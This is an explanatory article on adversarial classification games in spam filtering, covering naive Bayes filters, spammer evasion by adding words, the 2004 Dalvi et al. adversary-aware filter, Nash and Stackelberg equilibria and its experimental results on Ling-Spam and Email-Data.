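# Adversarial classification games from spam filtering: the 2004 model, Nash and Stackelberg prediction games, and their absence from deep-learning robustness

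## Spam filters, spammers and the order of moves

An adversarial classification game is a mathematical model of a contest between a learner, who chooses a rule for sorting items into classes, and an adversary, who alters some of the items so that the rule misclassifies them. In the classic case, email spam, the learner is a mail provider that runs a filter, and the adversary is a spammer who rewrites messages to get past it. *Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues at the University of Washington, modeled this contest as a game in which both sides incur costs. Between 2009 and 2012, Michael Brückner, Tobias Scheffer and Christian Kanzow developed versions in which the two sides move at once or the provider moves first. Researchers who later studied attacks on deep neural networks mostly used a simpler game and seldom returned to these earlier models.

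### How a filter scored a message

The first spam filters were lists of hand-written rules. The programmer Paul Graham also began with rules, and found that looking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam while wrongly flagging 1.2% of his legitimate mail. For six months he could not catch the last few percent of spam. He then had a program count words instead, which worked better than his rules, according to *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002). Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) had already tried the same idea at Stanford and Microsoft Research in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*.

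The method is naive Bayes. The provider takes a pile of spam and a pile of legitimate mail and counts how often each word turns up in each. If a word is ten times as frequent in spam, its presence multiplies the odds that a message is spam by ten. The "naive" part is the assumption that, within each pile, words occur independently of one another. That is false (a message with "mortgage" in it probably has "rate" in it as well), but it lets the provider multiply the evidence from all the words together. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

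$$\text{score}(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legit})}$$

The first term is the odds that the message is spam before anyone looks at it. Each term in the sum is the log odds of one word $x_i$, which is positive if the word is more common in spam, negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and near zero if it is about equally common in both. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

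In Graham's own mail, a message containing the word "sex" was spam with probability 0.97, and one containing "sexy" with probability 0.99. The log odds are $\ln(0.97/0.03) \approx 3.5$ and $\ln(0.99/0.01) \approx 4.6$. If spam and legitimate mail are equally likely beforehand, a message containing both words scores 8.1, which corresponds to a probability of 99.97%, the figure Graham reports.

A filter like this is a linear classifier. It gives every feature a fixed weight and compares the weighted sum with a threshold. Naive Bayes is one way to set the weights, and logistic regression, which spam researchers often called maximum entropy, is another. Naive Bayes works out each word's weight separately, while logistic regression sets all the weights jointly to predict the labels as well as possible. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained a filter of each kind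 on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages from before May 2004. When the thresholds were set so that each filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, logistic regression let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

### Why the threshold sits so high

A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a spam message that it delivers. Lowering the threshold trades false negatives for false positives, so the provider has to decide how many spam messages one lost letter is worth. Suppose blocking a legitimate message costs $\lambda$ times as much as delivering a spam. Blocking message $x$ then has an expected cost of $\lambda \cdot P(\text{legit} \mid x)$ and delivering it has an expected cost of $P(\text{spam} \mid x)$, so the provider should block only when

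$$\frac{P(\text{spam} \mid x)}{P(\text{legit} \mid x)} > \lambda$$

The threshold on the score is $\log \lambda$. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues chose $\lambda$ according to what happens to blocked mail. If the system deletes it, they set $\lambda = 999$, which blocks a message only when its spam probability is above 99.9%, the cut-off that Sahami and colleagues had used. If the system returns the message and asks the sender to try a private address, $\lambda = 9$ seemed reasonable to them, or $\lambda = 1$ if nobody minds the extra work for the sender.

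Their test corpus held 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. At $\lambda = 999$, the top setting, the plain version of the filter caught about 74% of the spam, and 99.43% of what it blocked was spam, which works out to two legitimate messages lost. Those two errors raised the filter's weighted error to more than four times that of having no filter, which would only have left the user 481 spams to delete by hand. One configuration blocked no legitimate messages and did better than no filter, but it needed exactly 300 word features and the whole training set. The experimenters concluded that naive Bayes was not safe enough for a system that deletes what it blocks.

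Others reached similar views from practice. Graham thought missing a legitimate message "an order of magnitude worse" than receiving a spam, so he set his cut-off at 0.9 (which corresponds to $\lambda = 9$) and double-counted words from legitimate mail to bias the filter further against that error. Fawcett, in *“In vivo” spam filtering*, reports an argument from the chief technology officer of the filtering company Brightmail: once a filter loses even a little real mail, users have to read through the spam folder again, so the filter saves them nothing. Fawcett adds that how much each kind of error matters varies between users, and that a researcher may not know it. This matters for the games because every result depends on payoffs that the modeller has to specify.

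### Ordinary drift and deliberate change

All of this assumes that future mail resembles the mail in the two piles, which it never quite does. Fawcett, then at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, combined an archive of spam from 2002 with his own legitimate mail and found that the weekly share of spam ranged from about 67% to 99%. The vocabulary changed too. Words like "nigeria" and "lagos" surged in week 18 of that year with a wave of advance-fee scams, and "christmas" surged around the holiday. In April 2003 spammers flooded inboxes with offers of playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men, and within months few of the words specific to that campaign had much predictive value.

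Statisticians call this concept drift, and the standard remedy is to retrain on recent data. Such drift happens whether or not anyone runs a filter, but some changes in spam happen only because filters exist. Fawcett describes how filters checked subject lines for phrases like "MAKE MONEY FAST!", so spammers dropped them. Filters then searched the body for "viagra", so spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or broke up words with invisible HTML comments. When filters began stripping out the junk characters and counting them as evidence, spammers changed tactics again. Dalvi and colleagues point out that learning methods for concept drift let the source of the data change over time but "do not allow this change to be a function of the classifier itself".

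Let $w$ be the filter's weights, $D$ the mail and $L(w, D)$ the provider's loss. Under drift, $D$ depends on the date, and the provider looks for the $w$ that minimizes $L(w, D_{\text{today}})$. Under deliberate change, $D$ depends on $w$, so the provider's loss is $L(w, D(w))$, and today's mail reflects how spammers responded to the previous filter. Sahami and colleagues tested their filter on messages that had arrived after the training messages, which is a fair check against drift. The test couldn't measure how spammers would respond to the filter, because none had encountered it yet.

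In real mail the two kinds of change are hard to separate. Notes on an Apache wiki from a talk by Geoff Hulten of Microsoft compare Hotmail spam in 2003 and 2004. Advertising for Viagra-type products rose from 17% to 34% of spam, and graphic pornography fell from 13% to 7%. That looks like drift in what sells, although a filter that caught pornography well could have had the same effect. The average number of evasion tricks per message rose from 1.33 to 1.73, which is difficult to read as anything but a response to filters.

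### What spammers did, and what it cost them

Graham's *So Far, So Good* (2003) notes that a spammer facing a filter based on a weighted sum can only add words with negative weights or remove words with positive ones. Adding even one word can sharply lower the score. One spam in Graham's collection scored 0.9027, barely over his 0.9 cut-off, because words like "madam" and "promotion" slightly outweighed words like "shortest". If the sender had added the word "perl", which had a spam probability of 0.01 in Graham's mail, the score would have dropped to about 0.02.

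The sender had no way of knowing that Graham wrote about programming languages, and much of the early research tested how well spammers could do by guessing. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, took a very short spam for anti-spyware software and padded it with random words, producing 1,000 variants at each length. With 100 common English words added, the filter SpamBayes classed 943 of the 1,000 variants as legitimate. Random dictionary words worked much less well, and even 400 of them got only 858 variants through. A second filter, CRM114, caught every variant. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports the criticism that the test messages carried very little header information, on which most Bayesian filters rely heavily. The SpamBayes figures therefore probably overstate how easy the attack was in practice.

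Lowd and Meek's study is larger and separates attackers who guess which words to add from those who probe the filter. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, presumably because so many spammers had already tried them. Words that were common in news or Usenet text but rare in spam worked far better. Adding fewer than 150 words from a well-chosen list got half of the blocked spam past either the naive Bayes or the logistic regression filter. An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones arrived needed only about 30. Logistic regression was more accurate on a fixed set of mail, but it was also more vulnerable to an attacker who found its best words. Its most negative weight was nearly five times as large as that of naive Bayes, on a common scale, and one word with that weight supplied 63% of what the median blocked spam needed to get through.

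The second ingredient of the games is what a spammer loses by evading a filter. Wittel and Wu observe that a spammer has to keep the message intact enough to sell something, and will take up a new trick only if the gain seems greater than the effort. In the literature on adversarial classification, the content, effort or money an adversary gives up to change a message is called the transformation cost. Graham estimated that at best 15 recipients in a million answered a spam, against 3,000 in a million for a mail-order catalogue, so spammers survived only because sending cost them almost nothing. He hoped that if filters forced them to water down the pitch until it read "Thought you should check out the following", fewer people would reply and some spammers would give up.

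### Best responses and two kinds of equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. A best response is the move that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other player's move. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or poker, one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. A general-sum game has no such restriction. Spam is general-sum because some losses to one side don't benefit the other. When a filter blocks a job offer, the provider suffers but the spammer gains nothing. When a spammer ruins a sales pitch to get it delivered, the provider doesn't benefit from the spammer's loss.

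A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves from which neither player gains by deviating alone, so that each move is a best response to the other. It suits situations in which neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. A Stackelberg equilibrium describes a different sequence. One player, the leader, commits to a move in public; the other, the follower, sees it and plays a best response; and the leader picks the commitment with that response in view. Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, define it in nearly these words. Let $U_L$ and $U_A$ be the payoffs of learner and adversary, $w$ a filter and $a$ a way of writing spam. The two conditions on the filter are

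$$\text{Nash: } w^* \in \arg\max_w U_L(w, a^*), \quad a^* \in \arg\max_a U_A(w^*, a)$$

$$\text{Stackelberg: } w^* \in \arg\max_w U_L(w, a(w)), \quad a(w) \in \arg\max_a U_A(w, a)$$

Under the Nash condition, the provider treats the spam as fixed while comparing filters, whereas the Stackelberg provider knows that a different filter would bring different spam.

### A game with two filters

Suppose the provider can run a strict filter or a lenient one, and the spammer can send plain spam or disguise it. The table lists the provider's payoff first in each cell.

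| | Disguised spam | Plain spam |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict filter** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Lenient filter** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The numbers are invented, but they have a plausible interpretation. The strict filter stops all plain spam, so a spammer facing it earns something only by disguising messages. The lenient filter lets through enough plain spam to keep spamming profitable, and the effort and lost sales from disguise then outweigh the gain from extra deliveries. The provider prefers plain spam under either filter because it is easier to catch.

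If both sides choose at the same time, the provider runs the strict filter, because strict gives it a higher payoff than lenient against both disguised spam (2 rather than 1) and plain spam (4 rather than 3). The spammer can work this out and disguises its spam. Strict and disguised is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the provider a payoff of 2.

If the provider commits first and the spammer sees its choice, the provider's best filter changes from strict to lenient, although the payoffs are the same. Committing to strict leads the spammer to send disguised spam, and the provider again gets 2. Committing to lenient makes plain spam the spammer's best response, and the provider gets 3. The lenient filter does worse than the strict one against each kind of spam, but committing to it changes which kind the spammer sends.

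The provider has to keep its commitment, though. Once plain spam is coming in, the provider could switch to the strict filter and get a payoff of 4. A spammer who expects the switch will disguise the spam from the start, and both players will again get 2.

A provider that can randomize does better still. The game is a standard teaching example with one point added to each of the provider's payoffs, and lecture slides from the University of Illinois work through the case in which the leader commits to a probability. If the provider applies the strict filter to a random half of the mail, the spammer earns one half from either kind of spam. The usual assumption is that the spammer breaks the tie in the provider's favour, here by sending plain spam (filtering slightly less than half the mail strictly makes this assumption unnecessary). Plain spam then goes through each filter half the time, and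 the provider's average payoff is 3.5.

The order of moves can matter for spam only because the two sides' interests are not exact opposites. In a finite zero-sum game where players may randomize, the value is the same whether they move at the same time or one after the other, a result that goes back to John von Neumann.

The order of moves in email is debatable. A provider's filter is already running when the spammer writes a message, and Wittel and Wu point out that the spammer can open an account on the target system and test drafts against it. That makes the provider a leader. But providers also retrain, so they are not bound by their first move, and some advice at the time was to hide the filter. Fawcett suggested concealing the techniques in use, and Virus Bulletin considered it vital that spammers get no feedback from the filter. In the two-filter game, hiding the filter would be a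 mistake, since the lenient filter earns 3 only because the spammer can see it. But concealment is sound advice against Lowd and Meek's probing attack, where the provider had trained its filter as if nobody would probe it and the attacker learned something from each test message about which words to add.

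## 2004: a filter that anticipates one best reply

Lowd and Meek's attacker sent test messages because it did not know the filter's weights. The spammer in the 2004 model knows the weights and the threshold, so it can calculate which changes will get a message through. The provider knows the spammer's costs, so it can do the same calculation. For each message that arrives, Dalvi and colleagues' filter looks for spam that a cost-conscious spammer would have rewritten into exactly this message, and it counts the probability of that spam as evidence against the message.

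### What each side gains and pays

A message is a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, such as whether each word in a vocabulary occurs in it. Its true class $y$ is positive (+) for spam and negative (−) for legitimate mail. The filter is a function $C$ that returns + to block a message and − to deliver it. The spammer's strategy is a function $A$ that turns each spam into the version the spammer sends. The spammer cannot change other people's mail, so $A(x) = x$ whenever $x$ is legitimate.

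The provider receives a payoff $u_L(\hat{y}, y)$ when the filter returns $\hat{y}$ for a message of class $y$. Correct decisions normally earn something and both kinds of error cost something. The provider also pays $V_i$ to measure feature $i$, and it may leave out features that are not worth their price. With $M(x)$ for the set of features that the filter measures, the provider's expected payoff is

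$$U_L = \sum_{(x,y)} P(x,y)\Big[u_L\big(C(A(x)),\, y\big) - \sum_{i \in M(x)} V_i\Big]$$

where $P(x,y)$ is the probability of each message before anyone tampers with it. The spammer's expected payoff is

$$U_A = \sum_{(x,y)} P(x,y)\Big[u_A\big(C(A(x)),\, y\big) - W(x, A(x))\Big]$$

Here $W(x,x')$ is the cost of turning $x$ into $x'$, the sum of the costs $W_i(x_i, x'_i)$ of changing each feature. Delivered spam earns the spammer a positive amount, blocked spam earns zero or a negative amount, and legitimate mail doesn't affect the spammer's payoff.

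In email the measurement costs hardly matter, because a computer can read every word of a message for almost nothing. But Dalvi and colleagues also had other uses in mind, such as counter-terrorism, where measuring one feature may require many staff and expensive equipment and may intrude on innocent people's privacy. The provider should measure a feature only if doing so raises its expected payoff by more than the measurement cost $V_i$. How much a feature helps depends on which others the filter already uses, so an exact search would have to try exponentially many subsets. Dalvi and colleagues instead used greedy selection, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that helps most. Their spam experiments didn't test this part of the model. Feature selection still affects the spammer, who gains nothing by changing a feature that the filter doesn't measure.

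### Why they did not compute an equilibrium

The paper states one theorem about equilibria, for a simplified model in which changing message $x$ into message $x'$ has a cost of either one unit or infinity, which rules the change out. Such a game always has a Nash equilibrium, and an algorithm can find one in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. Dalvi and colleagues omitted the proof for lack of space.

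The theorem has limited practical use. A vocabulary of 50 words allows $2^{50}$ different messages, roughly $10^{15}$, and the calculation needs the exact probability of each one under spam and under legitimate mail, which neither side knows. The cost model is also coarse, because it assigns the same cost to adding one word as to adding thirty.

Finding an equilibrium is much harder with general costs. With $n$ words there are $2^n$ messages, and a filter marks each one as blocked or delivered, so there are $2^{2^n}$ filters. Ten words give 1,024 messages and about $10^{308}$ filters. The best algorithms known in 2004 for Nash equilibria of general-sum games took worst-case time exponential in the number of moves, which adds a third exponential. Correlated equilibria, in which the players coordinate through a shared random signal, could be computed in time polynomial in the number of moves,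 but that number is already doubly exponential in $n$.

Dalvi and colleagues also doubted that an equilibrium was the right thing to compute. An equilibrium strategy assumes that the opponent plays optimally, which they considered "highly unrealistic" here, and game theory offers little guidance on playing against an opponent who does not.

"Adversarial Classification" left open whether equilibria exist in general and what form they take. Existence is easier to settle, because a finite vocabulary gives both players finitely many moves, and John Nash's 1950 theorem then guarantees an equilibrium if they may randomize. It is harder to determine what such an equilibrium looks like and whether the players can ever reach one without randomizing.

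### One reply each

Dalvi and colleagues worked through a short sequence of moves instead of solving for an equilibrium. The provider trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter as if nobody would tamper with the mail. The spammer then finds the best response to that filter, and the provider finds the best response to that spammer. The sequence could continue, but most of the paper stops there. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) points out that each player therefore adapts only once. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) calls this "forward myopic".

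The outcome is neither a Nash nor a Stackelberg equilibrium. In the two-filter game, a provider that started with the lenient filter would switch to the strict one once plain spam arrived. The procedure would stop there, although the spammer's next move would be to disguise its messages.

The derivation needs five assumptions:

1. Both players know everything relevant, including each other's payoffs and costs and the naive Bayes model that the provider learned.
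2. The spammer believes the provider is unaware of it, and so plans against plain naive Bayes.
3. The provider assumes that the spammer makes the optimal change to every message.
4. The training mail is untampered.
5. Changing a feature always costs something, and going from one value to another by way of a third is never cheaper than going directly.

The last assumption is harmless in most applications, since a spammer who could save money by making a change in several steps would do so. The first is standard in game theory. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that it was unlikely to hold in practice, though they thought each side could roughly guess the other's parameters. It is also an odd fit with the second, because the spammer knows every number in the provider's model but doesn't know that the provider is planning a reply.

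The fourth is hard to satisfy with real mail. A provider that collects training mail from live inboxes will also collect some disguised spam, as Lowd and Meek's result with random dictionary words suggests.

### The spammer's cheapest disguise

The spammer has to know where the threshold is. A provider that maximizes its expected payoff blocks $x$ when

$$\frac{P(\text{spam} \mid x)}{P(\text{legit} \mid x)} > \frac{u_L(-,-) - u_L(+,-)}{u_L(+,+) - u_L(-,+)}$$

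The numerator on the right is what the provider loses by blocking a legitimate message, and the denominator is what it gains by blocking a spam message. This ratio has the same role as $\lambda$ in the simpler rule. In logarithmic form, the filter blocks $x$ if $\text{gap}(x)$, the message's naive Bayes score minus the log of this ratio, is above zero.

If the gap is already zero or negative, the spammer sends the message as it is. Otherwise it has to close the gap by changing features. Replacing the value $x_i$ with $v$ lowers the score by

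$$g_{i,v} = \log\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legit})} - \log\frac{P(v \mid \text{spam})}{P(v \mid \text{legit})}$$

Since the score is a sum, the effects of several changes add up. Let $\delta_{i,v}$ be 1 if the spammer changes feature $i$ to $v$ and 0 if it does not. The cheapest successful disguise solves an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

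$$\min_{\delta} \sum_i \sum_v W_i(x_i, v)\,\delta_{i,v} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \sum_v g_{i,v}\,\delta_{i,v} \ge \text{gap}(x), \quad \sum_v \delta_{i,v} \le 1, \quad \delta_{i,v} \in \{0,1\}$$

The constraints require the changes to close the gap and allow each feature at most one new value. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage of $x$, or $\text{MCC}(x)$.

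This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items, each with a weight and a value, to fit the most value into a bag of limited capacity. Here the spammer has to reach a required value at the lowest total weight. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and the obvious shortcut can fail.

Suppose the gap is 2.5 and words cost 0.1 per character. A five-letter word lowers the score by 2.0, a seven-letter word by 2.5 and a three-letter word by 0.5. The five-letter word lowers the score most per unit of cost, but a spammer who adds it first also needs the three-letter word, for a total cost of 0.8. The seven-letter word alone closes the gap at a cost of 0.7. If every word costs the same, the spammer can minimize the total cost by adding the words that lower the score most until the gap closes.

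For the general case Dalvi and colleagues round the log odds to a grid, so that the gap becomes a whole number of small steps, and then use dynamic programming. Let $F(i, s)$ be the lowest cost of bringing the score down by $s$ steps when the spammer may change only the first $i$ features. Then

$$F(i, s) = \min_{v}\,\big[F(i-1,\; s - g_{i,v}) + W_i(x_i, v)\big]$$

with $F(i,s) = 0$ once $s \le 0$, and $F(0,s) = \infty$ for $s > 0$, because a spammer with no features left to change cannot close a gap. Leaving feature $i$ alone is one of the options, with a gain and a cost of zero. The algorithm computes each value once and stores it. With steps of 0.01, a gap of 2.5 is 250 steps, and a vocabulary of 1,000 words that can each be present or absent requires at most about 500,000 elementary operations. A finer grid gives a more exact answer and takes proportionally longer.

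Getting a blocked message delivered raises the spammer's payoff by $\Delta u_A = u_A(-,+) - u_A(+,+)$, so the spammer disguises the message only if $W(x, \text{MCC}(x)) < \Delta u_A$ and otherwise sends it unchanged. This sets a limit on how much the spammer will change any message. Work on deep networks after 2013 mostly fixed such a limit in advance instead of deriving it from the attacker's gain.

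One lemma in the paper lets the algorithm skip messages that are not worth disguising. If closing the gap would cost more than the budget $\Delta u_A$, even when every unit of cost lowers the score as much as the best single change does, the spammer does nothing. For example, if no word lowers the score by more than 1.0 per unit of cost and delivery is worth 20, disguising a message with a gap above 20 costs more than delivery is worth.

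Suppose a spam has a gap of 2.5. Each word the spammer can add lowers the score by 1.0 and costs one unit, and delivery is worth 20. Two words leave the message 0.5 above the threshold, so the filter still blocks it. Three words bring it to 0.5 below at a cost of 3, so the spammer adds them and earns 20 − 3 = 17.

### The provider's reply

The provider wants to know how likely a message $x'$ is to be spam, given that spammers disguise their messages in this way. Tampering does not change the overall share of spam, and it does not change the probability of $x'$ among legitimate messages. It changes only how often $x'$ turns up among spam. Let $P_A(x' \mid \text{spam})$ be that probability after tampering. It is the sum of the original probabilities of every spam that the spammer would send as $x'$:

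$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\, A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

The sum has two parts. One covers the originals that the spammer would have rewritten into $x'$. The other is $x'$ itself, which counts only if the spammer would send it unaltered. That happens if naive Bayes would deliver $x'$ anyway or if disguising it would cost too much. The provider then puts $P_A(x' \mid \text{spam})$ in place of the naive Bayes estimate and chooses the decision with the higher expected payoff. (The printed algorithm values a blocked legitimate message at the payoff for a delivered spam, which looks like a slip.)

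The example shows how large the correction can be. Suppose each of the three words occurs in 5% of spam and 12.5% of legitimate mail. Adding one of them then lowers the score by almost exactly 1.0, which includes the word's log odds and the loss of the small amount of evidence from its absence. Suppose also that the spammer always tries the words in the same order and that nothing else in the message would have helped it past the filter.

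A spam without one of these words is 19 times as common as the same spam with it (95% against 5%). The original with none of the three words is therefore $19^3 = 6{,}859$ times as probable as the disguised message was before tampering. Spam that already contained one or two of the words would also end up as $x'$, once the spammer had added the rest. Adding everything together gives

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = (1 + 19)^3 \, P(x' \mid \text{spam}) = 8{,}000 \, P(x' \mid \text{spam})$$

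The logarithm of 8,000 is about 9.0, so the message's score rises from 0.5 below the threshold to 8.5 above it. The original spam was only 2.5 above the threshold, so the disguise makes it easier to catch. Few legitimate messages contain all three words, but every spam of this kind now does.

A real filter sees only $x'$ and has to find the possible originals, and there may be exponentially many. Dalvi and colleagues narrow the search with a simple observation, their Lemma 5.1. If $x'$ is the cheapest disguise of some original, then undoing any one of the changes must bring the message back above the threshold. Had the message stayed below it, the spammer would have saved the cost of that change. In symbols, for every feature $i$ on which the original $x$ differs from $x'$,

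$$\text{gap}(x') + \log\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legit})} - \log\frac{P(x'_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x'_i \mid \text{legit})} > 0$$

In the example, taking out one of the three words raises the gap from −0.5 to 0.5, so all three words pass the test.

By another theorem, if $x'$ is the lowest-cost disguise of an original, it is also the lowest-cost disguise of every message between the two. The filter can therefore test one change at a time and consider only combinations of changes that passed on their own. The originals that differ from $x'$ by a single change give a lower bound on the sum, which in the example is $3 \times 19 = 57$ times $P(x' \mid \text{spam})$. Including all combinations of those changes gives an upper bound of 7,999 times $P(x' \mid \text{spam})$.

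The filter can stop calculating if the lower bound is high enough to block the message or the upper bound is too low to block it. Dalvi and colleagues found that the lower bound alone worked well in practice. In this example, the lower bound puts the message 3.6 above the threshold, so the filter blocks it with or without the full calculation.

### One word too many

Suppose the spammer spends one extra unit of cost to add a fourth word of the same kind, which it doesn't need to get past naive Bayes. The message's score is now 1.5 below the threshold. Removing any one word still leaves it 0.5 below, so no word passes the test of Lemma 5.1, and the filter finds no original from which the message could have come. The filter therefore uses only the probability that plain naive Bayes assigns to the message, and delivers it.

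Dalvi and colleagues do not discuss this case; it is an inference from their lemma. A second, odder inference, from their formula for $P_A$, is that the filter delivers the original spam with a gap of 2.5 if it is sent undisguised. A spammer who behaved as assumed would never send it in that form, because disguising it costs only 3, so its probability among spam after tampering is zero. The table lists the spammer's payoff in each case, with zero for a blocked message.

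| What the spammer sends | Cost | Payoff against naive Bayes | Payoff against the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original, unchanged | 0 | 0 (blocked) | 20 (delivered) |
| Three added words | 3 | 17 (delivered) | −3 (blocked) |
| Four added words | 4 | 16 (delivered) | 16 (delivered) |

A spammer who discovers that the provider has switched filters can go back to sending plain spam. A spammer who isn't sure which filter is running can add four words and get the message past both filters, so the provider wouldn't solve the problem by choosing between them at random.

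The filter is a best response to one exact spammer, and a real spammer can easily differ from that one. Wittel and Wu padded their test spam with a hundred words or more, and removing one of those words would rarely bring the score back over the threshold. A careful spammer has good reason to make more changes than necessary, because it does not know exactly where the threshold is. The attacker in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) accordingly changes up to a fixed number of words to push the score as low as possible.

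Dalvi and colleagues avoided equilibria on the grounds that real opponents do not play optimally. That objection also applies to their own filter, which relies on optimal play at least as heavily as an equilibrium would. Their filter also assumes that the spammer is replying to a filter the provider no longer uses.

### Tests on two mail collections

The experiments used two collections, each split into ten parts for cross-validation. Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams, and Androutsopoulos and his co-workers had already tried naive Bayes on it. Email-Data has 642 legitimate messages (370 about conferences and 272 about jobs) and 789 spams.

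Neither is much like an ordinary inbox. Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues reported in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* that Ling-Spam's legitimate messages come from the archives of a moderated mailing list for linguists, and that its spam is what one of them had received, without attachments, HTML tags or same-day duplicates. They noted that the list messages were more topic-specific than most people's mail, though less uniform than one might expect, and thought the corpus good enough for preliminary conclusions until better corpora became available. A filter trained on it presumably treats linguistics terms as signs of legitimate mail, so a spammer who knew the weights could add some unusually effective words.

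Dalvi and colleagues tested three ways of disguising a message. In "add words", the spammer can only insert words that are not already in the message, at a cost of one unit each. This models a spammer who won't change the sales pitch. In "add length", an inserted word costs 0.1 per character, as if the spammer paid for every bit sent. In "synonym", the spammer replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning, at a cost of one unit per replacement. Unlike the other two, this scenario represents the message with one feature for each word position, so repeated words count more than once.

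The spammer earned 20 for each delivered spam and nothing otherwise, which the experimenters treated as a budget of 20 words or 200 characters. The provider earned 1 for each correct decision and lost 1 for each spam it delivered. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the run, for each legitimate message it blocked. With these penalties, the payoff rule sets the threshold for blocking a message at spam odds of 5.5, 50.5 and 500.5 to one, or spam probabilities of about 85%, 98% and 99.8%.

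The table shows the results on Ling-Spam. In each cell, the first number is how many of the 481 spams got through and the second is how many of the 2,412 legitimate messages the filter blocked.

| Mail | Filter | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Naive Bayes | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Added words | Naive Bayes | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Added words | Adversary-aware | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
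| Added length | Naive Bayes | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Added length | Adversary-aware | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Synonyms | Naive Bayes | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
| Synonyms | Adversary-aware | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

With a penalty of 10, naive Bayes missed 94 spams when the spammer changed nothing and all 481 when the spammer could add words. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 under the same attack. Almost all of these were spams that naive Bayes would have delivered unmodified, so the spammer had no reason to change them. Replacing words with synonyms was a weaker attack on naive Bayes, which still caught 73 spams, because most words have only a few synonyms. But this attack was harder to counter. The adversary-aware filter missed 164 spams, 70 more than naive Bayes missed on unmodified mail.

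With added words and a penalty of 10, naive Bayes had an average payoff of 0.66 per message. This was slightly less than the 0.67 the provider would have received with no filter, because naive Bayes blocked two legitimate messages and no spam. The adversary-aware filter had an average payoff of 0.94, marginally better than the 0.93 for naive Bayes on untouched mail.

The advantage looks larger at a penalty of 1,000, where the adversary-aware filter earned 0.89 against the spammer and naive Bayes earned 0.54 on untouched mail. Nearly all of that difference comes from a single legitimate message that naive Bayes blocked and the adversary-aware filter did not. With so few errors of this kind in the corpus, the experiment is weak evidence of how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

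Dalvi and colleagues explain why the spammer's activity can reduce the number of false positives. The spammer rarely sends a blockable message undisguised, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate than it was before. The same mechanism lets plain spam through in the worked example. In the experiments, the spammer always disguised its messages when it benefited from doing so, so the provider got fewer false positives without letting plain spam through as a result.

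Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) saw a similar effect in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, which tested a related filter on 4,601 emails. Their filter blocked fewer legitimate emails than naive Bayes did when the spammer could add at most one word, and they gave the same explanation.

The attack did more damage on Email-Data because more than half of its messages are spam. If all 789 spams get through, the loss is greater than what the provider gains by delivering the 642 legitimate messages, and the average payoff of naive Bayes fell below zero. The adversary-aware filter still caught a large share of the spam in every scenario.

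Both filters ran quickly. Finding the spammer's best move and the provider's reply each took less than 5 milliseconds per email on average, except in the added-length scenario, where the spammer's calculation took about half a second. The experimenters also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on Email-Data, to roughly imitate ordinary drift. They left out the share of spam, which differs between the two collections, and the results were only slightly worse than with training on Email-Data itself. That is surprisingly good for filters trained on linguists' mail, but the test doesn't show whether the filter can cope with a spammer other than the one it assumes.

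In all of these tests the spammer followed the strategy that the provider had assumed, with the same costs and the same naive Bayes model. The experiments show that the algorithms compute the intended reply quickly and accurately enough to undo nearly all the damage from added words, but no experiment measures how much of that protection remains when the spammer replies to the new filter. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, describe the 2004 work as playing out "the first two steps of best response dynamics" and note that its adversary never responds optimally to the robust filter.

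### Why the payoff oscillates

Dalvi and colleagues did run a longer version of the game, simplified so that the spammer always replies to a naive Bayes copy of the filter. After each round, the spammer trains this copy on the current filter's decisions to block or deliver messages. It then goes back to its original spam and finds the lowest-cost disguise against the copy. The provider applies the adversary-aware method to the same copy, and its decisions on the newly disguised mail become the spammer's training data for the next round. In their tests, the copy performed about as well as the filter itself.

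On Ling-Spam with added words, the adversary-aware filter did better than naive Bayes in every round, and the advantage was largest when the penalty for false positives was 1,000. However, the game never settled, and the provider's average payoff alternated between two values.

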